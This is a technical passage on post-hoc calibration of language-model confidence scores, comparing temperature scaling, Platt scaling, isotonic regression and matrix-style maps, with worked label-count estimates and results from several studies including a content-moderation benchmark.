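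The best temperature depended heavily on both the model and the question set. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, and for Gemma3-4B it was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 combinations of model and question set where the temperature stayed within the search range, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature, 0.155 with one per question set, and 0.072 with one per combination.

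Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in 12 combinations and a higher ECE in seven. But it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and in the worst cases to one. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to send the less confident answers to a person, because fewer levels leave fewer possible thresholds. Platt scaling kept all the levels because every fitted slope was positive.

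Shen also tested that use. For each threshold, the procedure counts the calibration answers at or above it and the errors among them, then computes an upper bound on the true error rate. This bound, the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, is the highest error rate at which that few errors or fewer would still have a set probability, here 5% divided by the number of thresholds tried. The procedure picks the lowest threshold whose bound is at or below the allowed error rate. If no threshold qualifies, the model answers nothing on its own.

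With a budget of 20% errors, only three combinations qualified:

| Model and questions | Share answered without a person | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination qualified at 10%, mostly because there were only 200 questions. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most eight errors (4%) and still get a 10% guarantee. Gemma3-12B was right on 89% of the ARC test questions but didn't qualify even at 20%, possibly because it did worse on the calibration questions.

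Poor discrimination was the other obstacle. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, and a map that keeps the order of the confidences cannot improve it. Shen showed this by applying thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA. With raw confidences, all five models exceeded the 20% budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Using a separate temperature for each question set cut Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the model then answered 35% of the questions instead of 99%. Llama3.1-8B remained about 30 points over budget, and Gemma3-4B had no answers above the threshold.

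### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

The maps so far correct one number per answer. With logits for all K options, the analyst may also find that the model favours some options whatever the question. For example, it may prefer the letter A, or give a label a lower summed score because its name is long. A temperature cannot fix this because it divides every logit by the same number.

| Map | Corrected probabilities | Parameters | With 4 options | With 100 options |
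|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | softmax(z / T) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | softmax(aₖ · zₖ + bₖ) | 2K | 8 | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | softmax(Wz + b) | K² + K | 20 | 10,100 |
| Dirichlet calibration | softmax(W log p + b) | K² + K | 20 | 10,100 |

Vector scaling gives each option its own slope and offset. Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one option affect the probability of another, which can correct a model that regularly confuses two particular labels. Dirichlet calibration does the same using saved probabilities instead of logits, and with two options it is identical to beta calibration. The analyst fits all of them by minimising log loss over the options.

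*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of miscalibration that remains after temperature scaling. A ten-class image classifier passed a statistical test of whether its top confidence was calibrated, but for one class, the predicted probability differed from the observed frequency in the same direction in every bin. Dirichlet calibration brought that class's predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies.

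These maps can change the model's answer. If A has a logit of 1.0 and B has 0.6, an offset of −0.5 for A makes B the answer. This change may raise accuracy if the offset corrects a real bias toward A, or lower it if the offset reflects noise, so accuracy has to be checked again after the fit.

Overfitting is the main danger, and it grows quickly with the number of options. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while vector scaling lowered it to 1.3%, about the same as temperature scaling did. They concluded that a map with tens of thousands of parameters would always overfit a small calibration set. Kull and colleagues disagreed, and added a penalty on the offsets and on the entries of W that link different options. Penalised matrix scaling had the best average rank on log loss over 14 image networks, but its gain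 over temperature scaling was often small. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, log loss was 0.358 before correction, 0.209 with temperature scaling and 0.204 with penalised matrix scaling.

A simpler approach is to fit a separate binary map for each option against all the others, then rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to one. Rescaling can undo some of the calibration, and this approach can also change which option has the highest probability.

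### The CalArena comparison

The largest comparison of correction maps is CalArena, in which Berta and colleagues tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set. They ranked the methods by Post-Hoc Improvement in the Brier score and summarised the ranking as a *win rate*, the average share of competing methods that a method beats. They included the uncorrected model as one of the competing methods.

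For two classes, the best three maps on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds, and beta calibration. *Quadratic scaling* adds a squared term to Platt scaling's formula, which is the correct form if the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with different variances. The differences were small on classical tabular models, where the best win rate was about 0.6 and the uncorrected model's was about 0.5. Correction could help much more on images, where Platt scaling on the log-odds had the highest win rate, above 0.8, though in only 13 experiments. Platt scaling on raw probabilities made the classical tabular models worse.

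For more than two classes, structured matrix scaling performed best (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*). It fits a full matrix but penalises the offsets, the diagonal and the remaining entries separately, with penalties that depend on the numbers of labels and classes. The same method with a diagonal matrix came second, and ordinary vector scaling came third. Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration hardly improved on temperature scaling. With 1,000 classes, a full matrix was impractical, and the best map was a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the raw probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. Fitting each class separately made the 1,000-class models worse than no correction.

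CalArena includes no language models, so it provides only indirect evidence about them. Its finding that smooth maps beat binned ones may not hold for stated confidences, which already fall on a few round values. It also scores the probabilities of all the options, and Berta and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods could change for someone who needs only the confidence in the top option. The advantage of a log-odds offset is better supported, since it appears both in CalArena and in Shen's tests on language models.

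### Choosing a map

The choice of correction map depends on the type of score, the shape of the reliability diagram and the number of labels. The label counts below are rough.

| Score | Error in the reliability diagram | Labels | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the options' logits or probabilities | Confidence too extreme, or not extreme enough, throughout | A hundred or more | Temperature |
| All the options' logits or probabilities | Some options too high or too low, in a diagram drawn for each option | Several hundred, with every option well represented | Vector scaling, or matrix scaling with a penalty |
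| One right-or-wrong score | Most points on the same side of the diagonal, or accuracy below 1/2 | About 200 | Platt scaling on the log-odds |
| One score that covers the range from 0 to 1 | Different errors at the two ends | Several hundred | Beta calibration or quadratic scaling |
| One score with many distinct values | A rising curve with bends that the smooth maps miss | A thousand or more | Isotonic regression, centred if the ranking matters |
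| A few round stated values | Any shape, including a dip | Dozens for each value | The observed accuracy for each value |

If the raw ECE is already near its noise floor, it is usually best to apply no correction, as Qwen2.5-14B's results on ARC suggest. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the map with the fewest parameters that can correct the visible error. A more flexible map is worth using only if it lowers log loss or the Brier score on held-out labelled answers.

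## How many labelled examples are needed

Estimating each parameter of a correction map from a finite sample adds some error to the corrected confidences. Fitting a single temperature adds little error, so a few dozen labels may be enough. More flexible maps add more. Showing that a correction helped can take more labels than fitting it.

### The sampling error of a temperature

Let V be the second derivative of log loss derived earlier, the average variance of a question's logits under the corrected probabilities. If a single temperature really does suit the model, n labels give approximate standard errors of

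SE(1/T) ≈ 1 / √(n · V)

SE(T) ≈ T² / √(n · V)

In the earlier example of two-option questions with a logit gap of 3 and an accuracy of 80%, the best temperature is 2.16 and V is 0.8 × 0.2 × 3² = 1.44. The ranges below are 95% intervals, computed for 1/T and then converted to T.

| Labels | Standard error of T | Range of T | Range of corrected confidence (ideal 0.80) | Expected extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
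| 20 | 0.87 | 1.2 to 10.3 | 0.57 to 0.92 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 1.7 to 2.9 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.00025 |

Twenty labels give a very imprecise estimate of T, but the correction still improves log loss. The raw confidence of 0.95 has a log loss of 0.649, and both ends of the 20-label range have a lower one.

The last column follows from the standard error. Near its minimum, the loss rises by half its second derivative times the squared error in 1/T, which averages ½ · V · 1/(nV) = 1/(2n). The logit variance V cancels, so the expected increase in loss from fitting a temperature depends only on the number of labels, n. For a map with k parameters, the increase is roughly k/(2n), provided n is much larger than k.

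A correction lowers the loss on average only if the miscalibration it can remove adds more than k/(2n) to the loss. In the example, the ideal temperature lowers log loss by about 0.15, six times the 0.025 that estimation error is expected to add with 20 labels. A nearly calibrated model with only 0.005 to gain would need 100 labels to break even with temperature scaling and 200 with Platt scaling. Matrix scaling with 100 options has 10,100 parameters, so without a penalty it would need more than 30,000 labels to break even on a gain of 0.15. Isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters and adds levels as the data grow, so its error shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

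### Label counts in the Laya study

Khan and Misri measured these differences in their November 2026 study of Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters. Laya gives each option a logit in a single pass and generates no text, so the exact counts may not carry over to large generative models. The data are also synthetic. A language model wrote each of the 1,065 questions to fit a chosen label, then labelled it again without seeing that label, and Khan and Misri dropped the questions where the two labels differed.

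| Question type | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Fitted T (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.82) |
| 12 options | 270 | 72% | 0.95 | 4.20 (3.59 to 4.54) |
| Urgency score | 89 | 58% | 0.67 | 1.03 (0.75 to 1.41) |
| Yes or no | 25 | 96% | 0.84 | 0.47 (0.20 to 0.88) |

These temperatures multiply the ones that Laya's software already applies. The intervals narrow with n about as the formula predicts. They imply relative standard errors between 1.0/√n and 1.9/√n, compared with 1.8/√n in the worked example.

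As described earlier, fitting one temperature to all the questions raised pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because the two largest question types need opposite corrections. The fitted value of 2.43 suited neither, and more labels could not have fixed this. Averaged over the four types, ECE rose from 0.143 to 0.210 with the global temperature, even though each fit used about 850 labels. It fell to 0.089 with a separate temperature for each type, fitted on only 10 labels per type.

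Khan and Misri then counted how many labels per type each map needed to bring this average below 65% of its original value, or about 0.093. The other columns give the average ECE when the maps used all available labels.

| Map, fitted per type | Labels needed per type | On its own fitting data | On held-out folds | Held-out, mean of ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
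| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |

Histogram binning and isotonic regression always have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them, so that result doesn't show how well they work on new answers. Temperature scaling had almost the same error on its fitting data and on new answers, but it stopped improving early. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels per type and reached an error of 0.046 at the largest sample size, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

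The figure of 80 labels per type is accurate for only two of the four types, because each fit had 20 yes-or-no questions and about 71 urgency questions available. The held-out results also varied more between splits than they should have. Isotonic regression's result of 0.108 on the first split was almost five standard deviations from its average over the ten others. Histogram binning was the best map on the first split and Platt scaling was the best over the other ten, so a single split is a poor basis for choosing between maps.

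Fitting can also fail on small groups. Isotonic regression gave every yes-or-no answer a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. An ordinary fitting routine for Platt scaling produced a slope of nearly 80,000 on one small sample, until Khan and Misri limited the size of its steps. Laya's own software, however, requires 2,000 labels per type before it fits separate temperatures, far more than these results suggest are needed.

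Random folds put questions from the same source in both the fitting and test sets. Khan and Misri also ran a harder test, in which they fitted the temperatures on six of their seven datasets and applied them to the seventh, repeating this for each dataset. Average ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 on random folds. It fell on five datasets and rose on two, one multilingual and one about urgency. The urgency dataset held 78 of the 89 urgency questions, so only 11 remained for the fit when it was left out. The rise there may come from scarce labels as much as from a change in the questions. They repeated both tests on 33 versions of Laya. Separate temperatures helped 31 of them on random folds but only 21 with a whole dataset left out.

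Setting a separate confidence threshold for each question type can give much of the same benefit as correcting the scores. With a target of 10% errors, a single threshold let Laya answer 6.9% of the questions without a person using the raw scores, and 46.3% using the corrected scores, with 10.5% errors. One threshold per type on the raw scores reached 45.4%, with 10.3% errors, so most of the gain came from treating the types separately.

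### Checking a correction fitted on few labels

A suitable check depends on how many labels there are:

1. With a thousand or more labels, fit on one half and test on the other. With fewer, use *cross-fitting*: divide the labelled answers into five groups, or folds, and correct each fold with a map fitted on the other four. No map then corrects an answer that it was fitted on. Keep answers from the same document in the same fold.
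2. Repeat this with ten random divisions and average each answer's corrected log loss over the repeats.
3. Subtract each answer's corrected loss from its raw loss. The mean difference is the gain, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. Here n is the number of labelled answers, because repeating the split creates no new data.
4. Keep T = 1 unless the gain is at least two standard errors above zero.
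5. If the correction passes, refit it on all the labels and use that version.

In the worked example, the correction raises the loss on a right answer by 0.17 and lowers it on a wrong one by 1.44. The loss falls by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.65 across examples. The standard error of this average gain is 0.14 with 20 labels, about as large as the gain itself, and 0.05 with 200. The expected gain reaches two standard errors at around 75 labels, even ignoring the error in the fitted temperature. Ten labels may therefore be enough to fit a temperature, but a hundred is a sensible minimum for telling whether it helps.

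The rule for keeping T = 1 is so cautious that, with 20 labels, it would usually reject a correction that helps on average. A penalty that pulls T towards 1 is a reasonable compromise when the model is probably miscalibrated but labels are scarce. Another option is to use labels from other tasks.

### Thermometer

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small neural network to predict the temperature for a task that has questions but no labels. It works in three steps:

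1. Run the language model on each question and save its last *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits.
2. Use the small network to convert each hidden state into a positive number.
3. Average these numbers over the questions. The average is the temperature for the whole task.

The training data come from many labelled tasks. Each training step draws a batch of questions from one task, predicts a temperature in this way, divides the logits by it, and adjusts the network to lower the log loss on the batch. A weak penalty discourages extreme temperatures. The language model doesn't change, and running Thermometer adds about 0.5% to the time per answer.

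The main test used Llama-2-Chat 7B on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Shen and colleagues left out each subject in turn and trained on the other 56.

| Correction | Labels from the tested subject | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.260 | 1.760 |
| One temperature fitted on the other subjects | None | 0.119 | 1.253 |
| Thermometer | None | 0.078 | 1.220 |
| Temperature fitted on the subject itself | All | 0.062 | 1.205 |

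Thermometer lowered ECE on all 57 subjects. But a single temperature taken from the other subjects achieved 91% of the log-loss reduction available with full labels, compared with 97% for Thermometer. The model was overconfident on most of the exam, so even a crude correction helped a lot.

Shen and colleagues also fitted ordinary temperatures on limited numbers of labelled examples from the tested subject. Thermometer had lower ECE than these fits when they used fewer than about 30 examples. The formula above gives nearly the same number, since Thermometer's log loss was 0.015 higher than that of the fully labelled fit, and 1/(2n) equals 0.015 at n = 33. The agreement may be partly luck, because the formula is for log loss and they measured the crossover in ECE.

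The threshold of 30 depends on how closely the new task resembles the training tasks. On six sets of free-text questions, the model judged whether its own answers were right. ECE was 0.127 without correction, 0.071 with a temperature borrowed from other tasks, 0.065 with Thermometer and 0.029 with full labels. Thermometer improved little on the borrowed temperature, while full labels more than halved the remaining calibration error. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, Thermometer was not measurably better than the borrowed temperature for the same Llama model.

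Thermometer needs no labels for the new task, but it is trained on labelled examples from other tasks. Its performance improved sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and kept improving up to 56. It also needs the model's hidden states, so it can't be used through most commercial interfaces. The temperatures predicted with the 7-billion-parameter Llama also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so one trained network may work for a whole model family. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of models that improve their own answers, uses Thermometer.

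### Other ways to predict a correction

If tasks need different temperatures, individual questions may too. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, predicted a separate temperature for each input to an image classifier. Shen and colleagues tried this by removing Thermometer's averaging step, but separate temperatures did slightly worse than one temperature per task. Averaging removes much of the noise in the individual temperature predictions.

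Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted a separate temperature for each token. They added one transformer layer on top of the model's hidden states and trained it on a general collection of instructions and responses, without labels from the test tasks. The table gives ECE for Llama-2-Chat 7B.

| Correction | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
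|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.221 | 0.507 |
| Single temperature | 0.270 | 0.187 | 0.492 |
| Temperature per token | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.197 |

The single temperature does poorly here because Xie and colleagues fitted it to all the tokens in the responses, most of which are ordinary connecting words. This makes it a different baseline from a temperature fitted to labelled answers. The adaptive version was also trained with a different loss, which rewarded spreading probability evenly over the whole vocabulary whenever the model's top token was wrong. With two other losses, the adaptive version's ECE on MMLU was 0.149 and 0.226. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a loss that lowers confidence, which suits overconfident models. Xie and colleagues also compared different weights for this loss on MMLU and TriviaQA, so the test labels had some influence on the method.

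Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, that a single fitted temperature gave better calibration and discrimination than per-token temperatures or Platt scaling. They sampled several short answers, grouped them by meaning, and computed a confidence for each group. They argue that per-token temperatures overfit to filler words. Their version of Platt scaling had a slope and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which made it far more flexible than the two-parameter map. The fitted temperature also controlled the sampling, so it could change the answers as well as their confidences.

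Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, use the few labelled examples that many prompts already contain as a small calibration set. For each example, their calibrator, CalibFormer, records the probabilities the language model gives the possible labels when it has seen only the earlier examples. A network with 0.61 million parameters then uses these probabilities, and whether each prediction was right, to estimate the chance that the model's next answer is correct. CalibFormer needs only token probabilities from the language model, and Dhar and colleagues trained it once, on three models and ten tasks.

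CalibFormer was tested on eight new tasks and three new open-weight models, with 5 to 15 examples in the prompt. The average calibration error, measured with SmoothECE, was 0.181 without correction and 0.054 with it. Beta calibration reached 0.086 and isotonic regression 0.111, so even these maps helped when the initial error was large. Training the network to predict a temperature instead of a confidence raised its error to 0.075. A plain logistic regression on summaries of the same examples reached 0.057, which suggests that the choice of network matters little.

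In Dhar and colleagues' tests, the strongest existing alternative to CalibFormer was an ordinary temperature fitted on the prompt's examples, but it could make a nearly calibrated model worse. On a set of product reviews, Qwen3.5-9B had an error of 0.049 before correction, about 0.07 with a fitted temperature and 0.054 with CalibFormer.

Some methods use no labels. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) fits a temperature for a post-trained model using its base model. *TTCL* (2026) learns from several responses to each unlabelled question and improves the model's accuracy as well as its stated confidence, so it goes beyond post-hoc correction.

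### Fine-tuning or calibration

An analyst with access to the model's weights could instead spend the labels on fine-tuning, which can make the answers themselves more accurate. The risk is that a model trained on few examples becomes overconfident. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, developed a way to combine the two:

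1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labels.
2. Fit a temperature to its predictions on the other 30%.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it on all the labels.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to this final model.

Fitting the temperature on the fine-tuning examples would not work, because the model is already calibrated on those and the temperature would be close to 1. The procedure instead assumes that the final model is about as overconfident as the one trained on 70% of the labels.

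The experiments used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion on five text-classification tasks. The table shows log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the overall class frequencies, so a value above 1 means the predictions are worse than if the text were ignored. The calibration-only map has one slope shared by all classes and a separate offset for each class.

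| Model and task | Labels | No change | Calibration only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, film reviews (2 classes) | 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Llama, film reviews (2 classes) | 512 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Llama, bank queries (77 classes) | 154 | 2.24 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Llama, bank queries (77 classes) | 2,464 | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, film reviews (2 classes) | 32 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
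| Qwen, film reviews (2 classes) | 512 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The combination was usually the best choice, and its advantage over fine-tuning alone was often largest when labels were scarce. Estienne and colleagues write that it gave the best results in every setting, but Qwen with 32 labels is an exception. In that setting, every use of the labels made the probabilities worse, and the combination was the worst of all. This is likely because only about ten labels, 30% of the 32, were used to fit the temperature. Qwen got only about 5% of the reviews wrong, so more than half of samples that small would contain no errors, and the best fitted temperature for those samples would be zero.

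Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, also found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the task. Compared with only putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning roughly doubled log loss on two sentiment datasets and more than halved it on a dataset of user intents. Log loss is a safer measure than ECE in this study, which reports an ECE of 0.907 for a model that was right 95% of the time on two-class questions. That value is impossible if the option probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, because the top option then always gets at least 0.5.

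### Unbalanced calibration sets

Estienne and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, a temperature alone did much worse than a map with an offset for each class. They attribute this to a mismatch between the class frequencies in the task and those implied by the model's probabilities, which a temperature cannot correct. After fine-tuning, the temperature alone was the best map, presumably because fine-tuning had already corrected the mismatch.

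Offsets cause trouble if the calibration set has different class frequencies from the data the model will meet in use. Suppose an analyst labels 100 urgent and 100 ordinary messages, but only 10% of incoming messages are urgent. The fitted offsets will reflect the even split. If the messages within each class are otherwise similar, the analyst can adjust for this:

log-odds in use = fitted log-odds + log(class odds in use) − log(class odds in the calibration set)

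A fitted probability of 0.80 for "urgent" corresponds to odds of 4. Multiplying those odds by 1/9 gives 0.44, or a probability of 0.31. Estienne and colleagues did not test this situation, because their calibration and test sets came from the same distribution.

A temperature has no offsets, but it still depends on the mix of questions in the calibration set. In Laya's case, a set of only 12-option questions would give a temperature of 4.20, a set of questions with three to five options would give 0.75, and most mixtures would give a value in between. If the analyst can't fit a separate temperature to each question type, the calibration set should have the same mix of types as the questions the model will answer in use.

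An imbalance between right and wrong answers also increases the number of labels needed. If a calibration map includes an offset, the standard error of the offset, estimated on its own, is about 1/√(n · a · (1 − a)) in log-odds, where n is the number of labels and a is the model's accuracy. With 200 labels, the standard error is 0.15 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.32 for one that is right 95% of the time, because the more accurate model gets only about ten answers wrong. Estimating its offset as precisely as the other model's would take nearly 900 labels.

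## Why some models gain more than others

The gain from a correction is the calibration error before it minus the calibration error after it. One model can gain more than another because it started with more error or because the correction left less. The starting error depends on how developers trained the model, how the analyst prompts it and how many questions it gets wrong. The remaining error depends on whether the correction map suits the model's pattern of miscalibration.

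### Four patterns of error

Suppose a model answers two-option questions, half with a logit gap of 4 (confidence 0.98) and half with a gap of 2 (confidence 0.88). The table shows the effect of a single temperature under four patterns of accuracy. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured separately for each group where there are two groups of questions.

| Pattern | Right at 0.98 | Right at 0.88 | Fitted T | Error before | Error after |
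|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform overconfidence | 88% | 73% | 2.00 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Already calibrated | 98% | 88% | 1.17 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Wrong shape | 80% | 80% | 2.32 | 0.131 | 0.073 |
| Two groups with opposite errors | 88% and 99.97% | 73% and 98% | 1.29 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

Temperature scaling works best when a model is uniformly overconfident, because dividing the logits by a single temperature removes the whole calibration error. It cannot improve a model that is already calibrated. The ideal temperature for such a model is 1, but an estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.17. The table shows a fitted temperature that is one standard error too high.

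In the wrong-shape case, accuracy is 0.80 at both confidence levels, so the model should always report 0.80. No temperature can make two different gaps equal, and more than half the error remains. The small models that hit the upper limit on temperature in Shen's tests are a more extreme example.

When one group is overconfident and the other underconfident, the fit has no net benefit. At each gap, the confidence lies between the two groups' accuracies, so lowering it helps the overconfident group exactly as much as it hurts the underconfident one. Pooled ECE still falls from 0.033 to 0.024, which obscures the problem. Laya's question types had the same problem.

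### Six models on one moderation test

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open-weight, post-trained models on whether to flag content as harmful. The roughly 1,400 items come from seven public safety benchmarks, and about half are harmful. The model answers A to flag an item and B to leave it, and its confidence is the larger of the two answers' rescaled probabilities. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items by minimising log loss, measured ECE on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

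| Model | Wrong answers | T | ECE before | ECE after | Fall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.077 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.087 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 0.132 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.143 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.163 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.250 | 3.2 |

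Differences in starting calibration error account for about 96% of the variance in how much the error fell. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the fall is calculated from the starting error. The "after" column is more informative, with five of the six models finishing between 0.035 and 0.051 regardless of where they started. With about 700 test answers, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of roughly 0.03 if its confidences filled five bins, or 0.04 if they filled ten, so little detectable error remained in those five models.

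The ratio is almost uncorrelated with the starting error. OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B both started at 0.125, but OLMo finished at 0.048 and Qwen2.5-32B at 0.038, so their ratios were 2.8 and 3.5. Each of these final errors varied by about 0.01 between splits.

A model's starting error depends largely on its accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its share of wrong answers. Gemma and the two Qwen models started at 92% to 98% of that maximum because their confidences were nearly always close to 1, so their starting errors were almost equal to their error rates. Only OLMo had much more moderate confidences, and it started at 39% of its maximum. It got more answers wrong than any other model except Llama, yet tied for the lowest starting error.

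The fitted temperature measures how much the logits have to shrink, but it is a poor predictor of how much calibration improves. OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B needed very different temperatures for similar reductions in ECE.

Llama gained the most by ECE, but it gained less than Qwen2.5-7B by log loss. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest raw log loss, 2.44, and Llama's was 1.42. An infinite temperature would bring either model to 0.69, the log loss of always answering 50%, and the fitted temperature should do at least about as well. So Qwen2.5-7B gained roughly 1.75 or more, while Llama could not have gained more than 1.42 even with perfect answers.

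### Why Llama kept more of its error

Out of 100 harmful and 100 benign items, Llama would flag about 177, of which 92 are harmful, so its flags were right 52% of the time. About 66% of the 23 or so items it left alone were benign. Temperature scaling gives log-odds of +4 and −4 the same confidence, so it cannot make flags less confident than equally strong non-flags. Lowering the flag option's score by a fixed offset could, and it would also turn the weakest flags into non-flags.

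Hu also reports ECE by true label, which is 0.030 for Llama on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. These figures show which kind of mistake the model makes, but they are not targets for correction, because even a calibrated model can show large gaps between confidence and accuracy when an analyst groups its answers by a label that wasn't in its input.

Much of Llama's error seems to come from a tendency to answer A. Hu swapped the letters on three of the benchmarks, so that B meant "flag" instead of A. Llama's false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% on one benchmark and from 100% to 42% on another. The published error rates imply that its accuracy across the three rose from about 52% to 76%, which would halve its maximum possible error before calibration. The largest gain in the table therefore comes from one model with one prompt, and might have been far smaller with the letters reversed.

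The starting error also depends on the choice of confidence score. For all six models, stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 had a lower raw ECE than option probability (0.086 against 0.195 for Qwen2.5-7B), so a correction would have less error to remove. But option probability was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in every model, so it may be the better score to correct despite its larger starting error.

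### Why predicting text should produce calibration

If post-trained models start with large errors, it helps to know why base models usually don't. As the first section described, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated base model would be leaving an easy reduction in its loss unused. The calculation behind this is short. Take all the questions on which the model gives its leading answer a probability of c, and let a be its accuracy on them. Multiply the probability of every text that expresses the leading answer by e^τ, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The average log loss changes by

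log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss when confidence c is higher than accuracy a, and a slightly positive τ lowers it when c is lower than a. If c = a, no τ lowers the loss. With a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, the best τ lowers the loss by 0.023 per question.

A language model can't apply this adjustment directly, because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" a little less likely as its final answer, it has to change the probability of its first word, which might be "The" or "It's". So before it starts writing, it needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to reach each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra computation is enough to make the adjustment if the model has these estimates throughout the answer. They assume that training finds the adjustment, and prove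 weaker results that support this assumption.

The argument leads to three predictions:

1. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or in a sentence.
2. Training that does not minimise log loss can break calibration.
3. Step-by-step reasoning can break it even in a base model, because the model often can't tell where the reasoning will end.

Training with rewards affects calibration differently from training with log loss. Suppose that on some type of question, A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time, and the model answers A with probability p. Log loss is lowest at p = 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model toward certainty about an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

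Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the questions covered school mathematics, harder mathematics, trivia and obscure facts. The first section describes the results for direct answers from base models and for post-trained models, which matched the first two predictions. Reasoning harmed calibration mainly on the mathematics problems.

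Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Suppose a model reaches the same answer in 35 of 50 attempts, which gives a confidence of 0.70, but answers with that much support are right 98% of the time. Raising the confidence to match would take a temperature of about 0.2. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on the harder ones, so no single temperature would suit both sets.

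Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. They used base models of five sizes and three answer styles. When the add-on learned this easily, the model tended to be well calibrated. The test needs no answer key because it checks the predictions only against the model's own answers.

The argument also explains why Guo and colleagues found image classifiers overconfident in 2017. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training while the log loss on held-out data gets worse, whereas developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop before it rises.

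The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

### Comparisons that change one thing

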